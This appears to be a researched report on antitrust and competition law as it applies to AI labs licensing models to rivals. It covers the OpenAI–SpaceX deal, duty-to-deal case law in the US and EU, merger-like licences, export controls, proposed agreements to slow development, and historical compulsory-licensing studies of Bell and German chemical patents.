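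A settlement buys off a challenger when the payment persuades it to compete less. Both companies can profit from such a deal. In the invented market from the discussion of licensing profits, two equally efficient companies earn 711 each, while a monopolist earns 1,600. If one paid the other 800 to leave, each would end up with 800. Customers would be worse off, because the price would rise from 46.7 to 60.

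Drug companies have made deals of this kind, in which a company with a patented drug pays the maker of a cheaper copy to stop challenging the patent and stay off the market until an agreed date. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that such payments can violate antitrust law. An unusually large payment is a warning sign, because a company with a strong case has little reason to pay much more than the cost of defending its patent in court.

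An AI lab could do something similar without paying cash by offering a rival very cheap access to its model on condition that the rival drops a lawsuit and stops developing a competing model. A standard output restriction is much narrower because it leaves the rival free to build a model in other ways.

Nothing public suggests that SpaceX has agreed to compete less with OpenAI. It still develops Grok, put the Grok name on its coding tool two days before the agreement, and is still suing OpenAI. The Apple settlement is harder to judge because its terms are secret. It could have given Grok a better position on the iPhone, which would help competition, or just paid Musk's companies to drop their lawsuit. In the second case, other chatbot makers that Apple had treated the same way would have gained nothing and would have to bring their own lawsuits.

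## Can the law force a lab to share, or forbid it?

Neither the United States nor the European Union gives AI companies a general right to use a competitor's models. Courts sometimes order a dominant company to share, but a claim against one of today's labs would probably fail because several of them sell similar models. The law is more likely to hinder a deal that both sides want, especially if the deal works like a takeover or limits how fast the companies develop AI.

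### The American rule and its exception

A *duty to deal* is a legal obligation to supply a competitor, and US law rarely imposes one. Even a monopolist may usually choose its customers, as long as it decides alone.

The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case about ski tickets. One company owned three of the four major ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller competitor, Highlands, owned the fourth. They sold a joint ticket for all four until the larger company pulled out. It then refused to sell Highlands its daily tickets even at the retail price, and Highlands' market share fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent in four years. The Court ruled against the larger company, which had offered no efficiency justification. The Court took this as strong support for the jury's view that the company wanted to harm its competitor.

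The Court kept this exception narrow in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko*. Verizon, a telephone company, shared its network with competitors only because a telecommunications law required it to, and a competitor's customer sued over poor service. Verizon had never dealt with these rivals voluntarily, so its reluctance to help them did not suggest it was giving up profit to exclude them. The U.S. Supreme Court (2004) placed the Aspen decision "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and turn judges into price regulators.

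OpenAI's August notice to Cursor resembled the Aspen dispute in that OpenAI had supplied Cursor voluntarily for years and planned to stop while still selling the same service to other companies. But SpaceX would first have had to prove that OpenAI had monopoly power, or was close to getting it, even though Cursor's own users preferred Claude. A court would also have had to consider OpenAI's stated reason for leaving, even if it doubted that reason.

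Facebook's treatment of competing apps is probably the closest American precedent. Facebook let outside apps connect to its network through an API but refused apps that copied its main features, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued. In 2021 Judge James Boasberg ruled that a general policy of refusing API access to competitors was lawful. He thought cutting off particular apps that already had access might be unlawful, but those cutoffs had happened too long ago for the FTC to challenge in that case.

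By analogy, Anthropic's standard ban on competing uses carries fairly little legal risk, while a lab that supplies a rival and later stops takes somewhat more. This is slightly perverse, because it gives a lab that worries about a duty to deal a reason never to start supplying rivals.

### The European tests

EU law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, and courts treat a market share of 50 percent or more as strong evidence of dominance. EU law may require a dominant company to supply a rival it has never supplied, which US law almost never does.

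In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said that refusing is an abuse only if the service is indispensable, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the rival, and the owner has no objective justification. Home delivery was not indispensable, because newspapers could also reach readers by post or through shops, even if those methods worked less well.

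In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU court upheld an order requiring Microsoft to disclose technical information that competitors needed to make their server software work properly with Windows. Windows ran on nearly every office computer, so the competitors had no realistic alternative. The court also relaxed the other conditions. The European Commission had to show only that Microsoft's refusal threatened *effective* competition and held back technical development at consumers' expense, not that it would eliminate every competitor.

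The *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 went further. The energy company Enel X had an app for finding and booking electric car chargers, and Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Enel X could survive without Android Auto, but the Court of Justice said a refusal could be an abuse even if access was merely useful, because Google had built the platform for other companies to use. Google could refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to make the app work within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate price for doing so.

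| Test | What the rival must prove, besides the supplier's market power | How a claim to a model API would probably go |
|---|---|---|
| *Aspen Skiing* (US) | The supplier ended a voluntary, apparently profitable deal without a good reason | Earlier supply may be easy to prove, but the lab can point to distillation or a shortage of chips |
| *Bronner* (EU) | The rival cannot compete at all without the input | Fails while other labs sell comparable models |
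| *Microsoft* (EU) | The rival cannot compete effectively without the input, and the refusal holds back technical development | Fails for the same reason |
| *Android Auto* (EU) | The supplier built a platform for others, and the refusal harms competition | The best chance, if a court treats the API as such a platform |

The rules in the middle column are settled law, but the last column is an argument by analogy. No court appears to have applied any of these tests to a frontier model.

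A coding tool that lacks the best model may lose customers, but *Bronner* requires more than a disadvantage. The answer could change if one lab got so far ahead that only its model could do a job customers wanted. Even then, the lab could argue that its rivals would catch up before the case ended.

*Android Auto* helps rivals more because labs build their APIs for outside developers. A lab could reply that Enel X wanted to connect its own app, whereas a company that builds on a model API uses the model to do much of the work. The lab could also claim that distillation threatens its security, though the Court was concerned with the security of the platform, not with the owner's lead over competitors. OpenAI's December agreement might weaken the security defence, since OpenAI has now said that better protections let it supply a company it distrusted.

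A European court would also consider whether the lab had already been supplying the rival, because the Commission has long regarded cutting off an existing customer as more suspicious than turning away a new one. In the third quarter of 2026, the Commission adopted new guidance on how dominant companies exclude competitors, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

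### The order to share Google's search data

A US court can also force a company to share as a remedy, after finding that it broke the law in some other way. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to make its search engine the default on their devices. In September 2025 Mehta ruled that Google must share some of its data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

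Competitors that qualify can get parts of Google's index of the web and data on how people use its search results, Sharma (2026) explains in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*. They can also buy a five-year licence to show Google's results and text advertisements as part of their own service (*syndication*). In the first year a competitor can use the licence for at most 40 percent of its queries, and the limit is meant to fall after that so that competitors have to build their own search engines. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* reports that the index and user data come as a one-time snapshot and may help competitors build AI products as well as search engines.

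Google has appealed, asking the higher court to throw out the whole ruling. It argues separately that AI companies such as OpenAI should get no data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) quoted Google's claim that AI products "did not even exist" in the period the case covered. In May 2026, Mehta declined to suspend the order during the appeal because sharing was still months away and Google faced no immediate harm. The government must notify him 45 days before any sharing begins, and Google can then ask again for a suspension.

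In November, the technical committee that oversees the order was still advising Mehta on how it should work. The committee told him that AI companies could receive syndicated results without using them for "grounding", which means giving a model search results to base its answers on (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

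The order does not require Google to share Gemini. It rests on a finding that Google broke the law, so it creates no duty for companies that have only built a better product. But if a frontier lab illegally maintained a monopoly, a court might order similar remedies, such as API access for approved competitors, with limits on use and an end date. This would probably take a long time. The US government sued Google six years ago, in 2020, and a lab can release several generations of models in that time.

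### Europe's rules for switching providers

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services the right to switch providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. From January 2027, the old provider can't charge them for switching.

These rules would have done little for Cursor's users. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that they protect customers who want to switch providers, but not customers whose provider wants to stop serving them.

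The Next Web also noted that nobody has ruled on whether the Act covers a model API. The Act applies to services that give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. A lab could argue that it sells answers rather than computing, while a customer could argue that it pays for a model running on the lab's servers, like any other cloud software.

Even if the customer won this argument, it would not get the model. The Act lets customers take their input and output data, but exempts the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. A coding company could therefore move its saved requests and answers to a competing lab, but it would still have to adapt its product to a different model.

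### When a licence restricts competition

Courts and regulators have less reason to object to a licence that both competitors want, because it usually gives customers another product to choose from. But a licence is an agreement, so it must comply with Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibit agreements that restrict competition.

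US courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as automatically illegal, or illegal *per se*, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. They judge most other agreements, including ordinary licences, under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

Antitrust law allows OpenAI to charge SpaceX for each token that Grok Build's customers use. The contract would be hard to defend if it also set the prices SpaceX charged those customers, or reserved large companies as customers for Codex. A promise by SpaceX to stop developing Grok would be even harder to defend. A restriction on how SpaceX uses the model's outputs is easier to defend because it makes OpenAI more willing to supply the model. But no court seems to have decided whether such a restriction in an AI contract complies with antitrust law.

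Some less obvious clauses also carry risks. A lab that bills a rival by the token learns how much the rival sells, so it should probably keep that information from the people who set its own prices. European rules on technology licences have long denied automatic protection to *exclusive* grant-backs, which stop the licensee from licensing its improvements to anyone else.

Labs must also decide separately whom to refuse. Anthropic can turn away xAI on its own, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to do so together, xAI could accuse them of a boycott. So when labs share information about distillation, they can tell each other which accounts look suspicious, but each should decide for itself whether to close them.

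A similar question has come up about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. Aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an April analysis in ProMarket, which argued that the programme could violate Section 1 because members share sensitive technical information and get a model that others can't buy. The case looks weak if Anthropic alone chooses the members, since a company is allowed to choose its customers. It would be stronger if Google and Microsoft helped decide which competitors to exclude.

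### Licences that work like takeovers

A licence can give a company most of what it would get by buying a competitor. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small AI lab, including two of its founders. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and reportedly paid about $650 million in total. Inflection remained a separate company and moved into software for businesses.

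The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. In September 2024 it found that Microsoft had acquired part of Inflection's business by taking on its team along with its know-how and the licence. The CMA cleared the deal after an initial review because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024) had reported in April that the CMA's head, Sarah Cardell, was worried about an "interconnected web" of AI partnerships and investments.

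The European Commission also concluded that the Inflection deal amounted to a merger, but it lost its power to review the deal when the Court of Justice limited which cases national authorities could refer to the Commission. In the United States, merger law covers asset purchases, which can include exclusive licences but usually not non-exclusive ones.

A licence alone, even an extensive one, does not necessarily count as a merger. The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for review, because Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI but not control. OpenAI's agreement with SpaceX is much further from a takeover, since it covers only hosted access and neither company announced staff transfers. A lab that licensed a struggling rival's weights and methods and also hired its researchers would be more likely to face merger review. Google combined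 licensing with hiring in 2025, when it hired Windsurf's leaders and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology, reportedly for $2.4 billion.

### The June 2026 export controls

A government can also block access on national security grounds, regardless of how the deal would affect competition. In June 2026, the Trump administration issued an export control order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amazon and other companies had warned that users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards.

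Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer from another country, US export law can treat this as sending the technology to the engineer's home country. This is called a *deemed export*.

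Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions named in an annex to his letter. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the letter removed the licence requirement for those institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5, which returned worldwide around the end of the month after the government relaxed the remaining controls.

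The permission covered named recipients, so a rival on the list could presumably use Mythos 5 itself but not pass it on to customers who weren't on it. A company like SpaceX needs to do that to offer a model in a coding tool. Semafor also reported that the US government was concerned about a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A lab that wants to license its strongest model may therefore have to satisfy the government about the rival's owners and partners too.

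The extent of this power is uncertain. The Commerce Department had previously told cloud companies that letting a foreign customer use software remotely is not by itself an export. Sending a foreign rival a file of weights is much easier to describe as an export than answering its requests from a server in the United States. The June controls covered both, but Anthropic resolved the matter through talks, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

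### Agreements to slow down

The other disputed kind of cooperation is *pacing*, developing AI more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in an essay on 12 September 2026. He also proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on development.

A lab can slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law. But if several labs agree to slow down, a court might treat this as an agreement to produce less, which is normally illegal *per se*. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court puts in this category. The firm thinks labs would face much less legal risk if they invested in safety research together but set their timetables separately.

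In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition. A professional association had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs would argue that their case is different, since they would be delaying a dangerous product rather than keeping up the price of a useful one. The distinction is reasonable, but no court has accepted it for AI.

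In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) examined four ways to organise a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett had proposed all four earlier.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Little, if there is no hidden agreement |
| The labs sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | Considerable, because a court would ordinarily condemn it *per se* |
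| Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor says so | Still risky, but independent tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
| A law requires the labs to pause | None for complying with it |

A hidden agreement can be hard to distinguish from companies independently reaching the same view. On 18 September, paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Public praise is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, and US courts require more than similar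 behaviour to prove one. But the suit shows why a lab's lawyers might tell its executives to stay quiet.

European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. The case is a good argument against AI labs agreeing on a maximum level of safety, but a weaker one against agreeing on a minimum, which each lab could exceed.

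Pacing and licensing can also be part of the same deal. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any responsible project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead suggests that a promise only to stop competing might count as a unilateral decision by OpenAI. But OpenAI says it would work out the details through agreements with the other project. If OpenAI handed over its training methods and agreed to leave the race, regulators would have good reason to review the deal as a merger or a cartel.

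### Safe harbours and the cartel objection

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The terms used for such protection have different meanings. An *exemption* is a law that puts some conduct outside antitrust law. A *safe harbour* protects companies that meet stated conditions. *Guidance* only explains how the authorities intend to enforce the law, so private plaintiffs can still sue, as the AI subscribers did.

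US companies have little official guidance to rely on. The FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies were still revising them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an intrusion or ways to block it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing incident reports and weaknesses in AI models, but says it does not settle whether labs may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also helps a little. Courts apply the rule of reason to joint research that qualifies under the act, and partners who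 notify the government in advance can avoid triple damages. But Congress intended the act to help companies do research together, so it fits poorly with an agreement to do less research.

Felstead proposes that Congress consider laws modelled on these frameworks, alongside clearer guidance from the agencies. According to aicentral, the International Center for Law & Economics proposed protecting research cooperation between companies with a combined market share of up to 25 percent. A threshold like this would help small labs, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would probably exceed it in any market where their cooperation mattered.

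Most officials who have commented oppose an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He fears established companies would use the regulations to keep out new ones. White House adviser David Sacks called the exemption a pretext for a cartel, Clubic reported. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* described resistance in Congress.

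The objection is worth taking seriously even if the labs are sincere. Suppose three leading labs agree that any model able to find serious software flaws must pass a test that costs $50 million. They can spread this cost over billions in revenue, but a small competitor might have to give up. Even a good test could therefore protect the labs that designed it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

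OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not need a waiver to talk about safety. The three companies had been doing so for weeks and were also working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. This weakens the case for a broad exemption, but Lehane was talking about discussions, and a binding agreement to slow down is much riskier.

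In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether labs need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not attribute the answers to named experts. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, such as a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert preferred direct regulation, arguing that the leading developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep their models safe.

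A business review letter seems a sensible way to handle joint testing or incident reports, where the labs can describe exactly what they plan to share. It would reassure them less about a coordinated pause, because a letter cannot stop customers or state governments from suing. If the public wants the leading labs to slow down together, a law requiring it would be safer than a private agreement, and it could apply to labs that refused to sign one.

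## Does sharing make the market more competitive or more dependent on the leader?

OpenAI's agreement with SpaceX gives Grok Build's customers more models to choose from, but it doesn't add to the number of companies that can build a model like Astra. Sharing can therefore increase competition between products while the market remains as dependent on a few labs as before, or becomes more so.

A company with access to a leading model can sell a good coding tool or legal assistant without first paying to train a model. Customers get more choice, prices may fall, and fewer companies spend money on nearly identical research. But that duplicated research also produces independent suppliers. If SpaceX stopped developing Grok because it could buy GPT, it would save a lot of money, but OpenAI would have one fewer competitor. SpaceX would also have little protection if OpenAI later raised its prices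 or cut off access. Competitors that supply each other also have new ways to coordinate.

The best measurements of these effects come from two episodes in which the US government gave companies access to other people's patents.

### Bell's patents

In the 1950s AT&T's Bell System ran most of America's telephone service. Its operating companies bought their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. The US government had sued in 1949 to break up the Bell System. A 1956 settlement left it whole but required it to license 7,820 existing patents for free to almost anyone who asked, and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

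*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used citations to measure how much other companies built on Bell's patents, since new patents cite the older ones they build on. It compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others that had the same publication year, technical field and number of earlier citations. Until 1954, both groups attracted new citations at about the same rate. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17 percent more than the 0.115 expected from the comparison group. The increase began a year before the settlement, probably because Bell had already offered to license its patents in 1954.

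Four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the settlement. They did not cite Bell's patents any more than before, which makes it less likely that other companies cited them more just because Bell's fields had become fashionable.

Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. Before the settlement, Bell had preferred cross-licences, and start-ups had few patents to offer in return.

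In telephone equipment, however, the free licences had almost no effect. About 42 percent of Bell's patents were mainly used there, but nearly all the extra citations came from other industries. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. One witness told Congress it was "rather a useless thing" to have permission to make equipment that nobody could buy. The 2020 journal version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* reports the same split between telecommunications and other industries.

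According to a summary of the study published by the Toulouse School of Economics (2018), compulsory licensing works only if the dominant company cannot shut competitors out of the product market. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, since telephones differed from other industries in many ways. But the explanation fits what Bell did, and Bell kept filing telephone patents, so there was still room for new ideas in telephony.

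SpaceX is in a much stronger position than a telephone maker was in 1956, because it owns Grok Build and can sell to developers without OpenAI's permission. But the Bell results probably overstate how much start-ups gain from access to a lab's model. Outside telecommunications, the settlement barred Bell from competing with the companies that used its inventions. OpenAI has made no such promise to companies that build on its models, and it sells Codex to many of the same customers.

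### Teaching companies to make transistors

Bell had begun to license the transistor earlier, partly to avoid looking like a monopolist during the lawsuit. In April 1952, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on the technology, which included a visit to Bell's transistor factory. Afterwards, 30 companies bought licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties.

According to Watzinger and colleagues, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 52 percent, starting in 1953. They did not rise much further in 1956, when the licences became free. This suggests that standard terms mattered more than the price, and the symposium may have mattered too. Foreign companies could also use Bell's patents for free but got no technical help, and the effect on them was smaller. But the transistor was so important that its patents might have gained more citations than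 the comparison group anyway.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping the American semiconductor industry start. He pointed both to Bell's generous licences and to researchers who left, such as William Shockley, who founded his own company. The citation data support his point about licences, since the increase came from inventors with no connection to Bell.

### German chemical patents after the First World War

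During World War I, the United States confiscated over 4,500 chemical patents from enemy owners, including the German companies that led the industry. Between 1919 and 1926, 326 American companies took licences to 727 of them.

*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) divides the affected areas of chemistry into 7,248 narrow subfields, 336 of which contained a licensed patent, and compares how much American inventors patented in each before and after the licences. Patenting rose by about 20 percent in the licensed subfields relative to the rest. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase.

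The size of the effect is uncertain. When Moser and Voena counted each patent only in its main subfield, the estimate fell to 8 percent, which could easily be due to chance. But subfields with more licences still gained more, and that result was statistically strong.

The effect also took a long time to appear. American inventors' patent applications increased most from about 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences. One reason may be that the patents left out important details. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a German gout drug from the confiscated patents. The German company BASF had left critical details of its Haber-Bosch process out of its patent application, and American companies needed nearly a decade to reproduce it.

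Companies seem to have learned mainly by making the products themselves. When the chemical company Du Pont held a licence in a subfield, its patenting there increased about four times as much as when another American company held one. This comparison is only suggestive, because Du Pont chose which patents to license.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that forced licensing encouraged the original inventors rather than discouraging them. Invention in Germany was 28 percent higher in the fields where the American licences applied. Bell built on its own patents less after 1956, but the drop was less than a third as large as the increase among other companies. But each episode involved a single batch of existing patents. A lab that expected the government to open every future model would have a much stronger reason to invest less.

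### Why a hosted model is different from a patent

A patent licence gives a company permission to use an invention it can already read about, whereas hosted access gives it a finished product without explaining how it was made. The chemist in the 1923 case had incomplete instructions, while an engineer at SpaceX gets excellent answers from GPT but no instructions for building a similar model.

So a company that resells a hosted model can improve its product within days instead of waiting nine years. But it may never learn to build such a model, except through distillation, which the contract will normally forbid. The historical studies are a better guide to sharing training methods, and they suggest that companies learn slowly from documents when nobody teaches them. An AI company might learn faster than a chemical company in the 1920s because it can test ideas in software instead of building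 a plant, though it would still need a lot of computing power.

Bell also could not take its patents back, so a start-up could safely build a business on them, whereas a lab can close an API account. Both studies counted patents, which show how much companies invented but not whether customers paid less.

### Do licensees stop building their own models?

In September, when OpenAI still planned to leave Cursor, IDC expected the withdrawal to make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic and give SpaceX a stronger reason to improve Grok. If IDC was right, the December agreement should leave SpaceX less dependent on Anthropic, but also with less urgent need for a first-rate coding model of its own. The memo to xAI's staff about losing Claude is consistent with IDC's reasoning.

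So far, most companies with access to a rival's models have kept building their own. Microsoft trains models despite its licence from OpenAI, Cursor developed Composer 2 while reselling its competitors' models, and SpaceX still develops Grok. IDC reported "meaningful adoption" of Grok 4.6 in Cursor, without giving a figure, and thought Cursor's users regarded the model more highly than the wider industry did.

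Apple is the clearest example of reliance, since it is basing its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. If Apple holds the resulting weights, Google cannot easily take those models away. But Apple would need another source, or a much better research team, for the generation after that.

These are some of the richest companies in the world, apart from Cursor before its sale, so they can afford to buy a model and build one at the same time. A small software company that could never have trained a frontier model gives up nothing by renting one. The concern is a company in between, which could have become a serious developer but decided not to because access was cheap. Outsiders would probably never learn of that decision.

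### How much can the leader raise its price?

The quality of a licensee's next-best option limits its dependence on the leader. Suppose a coding tool earns 100 from each customer and pays the leading lab 40 for tokens. Another lab's model also costs 40, but customers like it less, so the tool would earn only 85. The tool would keep 45 per customer if it switched, so the leader can raise its price to 55 before switching becomes more profitable.

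| The tool's other options | Highest price the leader can charge |
|---|---|
| A rival model that is equally good | 40 |
| A rival model that lowers revenue by 15 | 55 |
| The same model, plus 10 per customer to rebuild the tool around it | 65 |
| No usable alternative | Almost 100 |

The leader's power comes from its lead and from how hard it is for the rival to switch suppliers. If other labs catch up quickly, the lead gives it little power by the time a contract comes up for renewal.

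Composer 2 came within 3 points of GPT-5.4 Thinking on Cursor's own test, and many customers would probably not pay five times as much per input token for GPT-5.4's small lead. But OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and a leader can make its customers dependent again each time it releases a better model.

Tools that offer several labs' models make switching between them easier. A developer using Grok Build can pick another model from a menu and keep the same editor, files and habits. This protects developers better than it protects the tool's owner, because the owner still needs the labs to supply the models.

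Grok Build's menu of models may also become less useful over time. IDC argued that a model can work better when the same company designs its *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, files and instructions. OpenAI can develop new models with Codex in mind, and Anthropic can do the same with Claude Code. If this matters a lot, GPT in Grok Build will always be a little worse than GPT in Codex, even if SpaceX pays for the same model. SpaceX also has a reason to tune its harness for Grok. IDC did not measure these advantages, and it also saw value in letting developers choose different models for different tasks.

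The agreement also prevented a natural experiment. If OpenAI had left on 12 November, the number of its users who moved to Claude, Grok or Codex would have shown how interchangeable the models are.

### Can licences help competitors collude?

Competitors would often like to keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. In *Cross-Licensing of Competing Patents as a Facilitating Device*, Eswaran (1994) argued that a cross-licence can reduce this temptation by making retaliation more damaging.

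Suppose two companies sell different but competing products, and each earns 100 a year while both keep their prices high. If one cuts its price, it earns 160 for a year, until the other responds with an ordinary price war in which each earns 70 a year. The company that cut its price first gains 60 once and then loses 30 every year, so its losses cancel the gain after two years of the price war.

Now suppose a cross-licence lets each company make the other's product too. Each normally sells only its own, but in a price war both sell both products, and each earns only 30. Cheating now costs a company 70 a year, which wipes out the gain within the first year. The threat of fiercer competition therefore deters cheating, and customers keep paying high prices.

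Royalties offer a simpler method. In the invented market used earlier, two equally efficient companies charge 46.7. If each agrees to pay the other 20 for every unit it sells, both treat that payment as a cost and sell less. The price rises to 60, which is what a monopolist would charge. Each company pays and receives 400, so the payments cancel out, but the higher price raises each one's profit from 711 to 800. In *Cross-Licensing and Competition*, Jeon and Lefouili use a model to show that agreements between pairs of companies can sustain the most profitable royalty for the whole industry, even with more than two competitors and whether the agreements are public or secret.

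A royalty-free licence avoids that problem, but *Optimal Cross-Licensing Arrangements* finds that royalty-free deals between established companies give them a stronger incentive to sue newcomers over patents. SAIL, the royalty-free patent group that includes Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, could create the same incentive, though the danger seems modest for now because a newcomer can join for an annual fee. According to Scherer, SAIL's manager wants the group to be very open but to keep out companies with a history of ignoring intellectual property. The group has not decided whether Chinese labs may join.

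Neither theory of collusion fits the agreement between OpenAI and SpaceX well. As far as outsiders know, payments go only one way, and SpaceX owes OpenAI nothing when a customer uses Grok or Claude. SpaceX also can't use GPT to start a price war, because OpenAI sets the price of the tokens and can stop supplying them. A deal in which two labs exchanged weights, or paid each other royalties on all their sales, would be much more worrying.

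Anthropic's relationship with SpaceX is a little closer to Eswaran's example, since each supplies the other with something important. Anthropic could withdraw Claude from Grok Build, and SpaceX could stop renting computers to Anthropic when its contract allows. The risk of losing these supplies might discourage either company from competing too aggressively, or it might only encourage them to honour their contracts. There is no public evidence that they have coordinated prices.

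### Who gains from each kind of access

Resold hosted access mainly increases competition between products, but it does not necessarily lower their prices. In the worked example of licensing, a high per-unit royalty left the price customers paid unchanged, while a fixed fee lowered it. A customer who likes Grok Build gains from having GPT inside it even at the same price. Other suppliers, such as Anthropic, may lose some business.

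A rival that licenses the weights becomes a second seller of the same model. It can set its own price and keep serving customers if the licensor withdraws future versions, which protects buyers for as long as the model remains good enough. Only access to training methods, or a very effective distillation deal, is likely to help a rival become an independent developer of frontier models.

| What the rival gets | Competition it adds | What the rival still needs | Who gains most |
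|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for its own staff | Little, beyond faster work on its own products | Continued supply at a fair price | The rival, modestly |
| Hosted access to resell | Another product using the same model | Continued supply, and every new version | Customers who prefer the rival's product, and the licensor if the price is high enough |
| Permission to train on outputs | A cheaper or more specialised model | New answers to learn from, or its own research | The rival and users of small models |
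| Weights | A second seller of the same model | The next generation | Customers, through lower prices and safer supply |
| Patents | More companies free to use known inventions | The know-how that patents leave out | Companies with few patents to trade |
| Training methods | Possibly another frontier developer | Computing power and skilled staff | The rival, and later its customers |

The number of companies that can get a licence also matters. Bell had to license almost anyone, and small companies responded most because they had previously lacked bargaining power. A private deal between two AI giants does nothing for small companies. SpaceX could offer OpenAI a popular coding tool, and perhaps computing power one day, while a start-up with five employees can offer only money. A public API with stable terms would probably help that start-up more than any number of licences negotiated between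 the leading labs.

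## Would sharing slow the race to build more powerful AI, or speed it up?

A licence to a rival would probably speed up development at first, because the rival gets better tools or methods. It could slow development later by reducing the value of getting there first. But the theoretical models in which sharing slows the race assume much fuller sharing than any lab is known to have offered a direct competitor.

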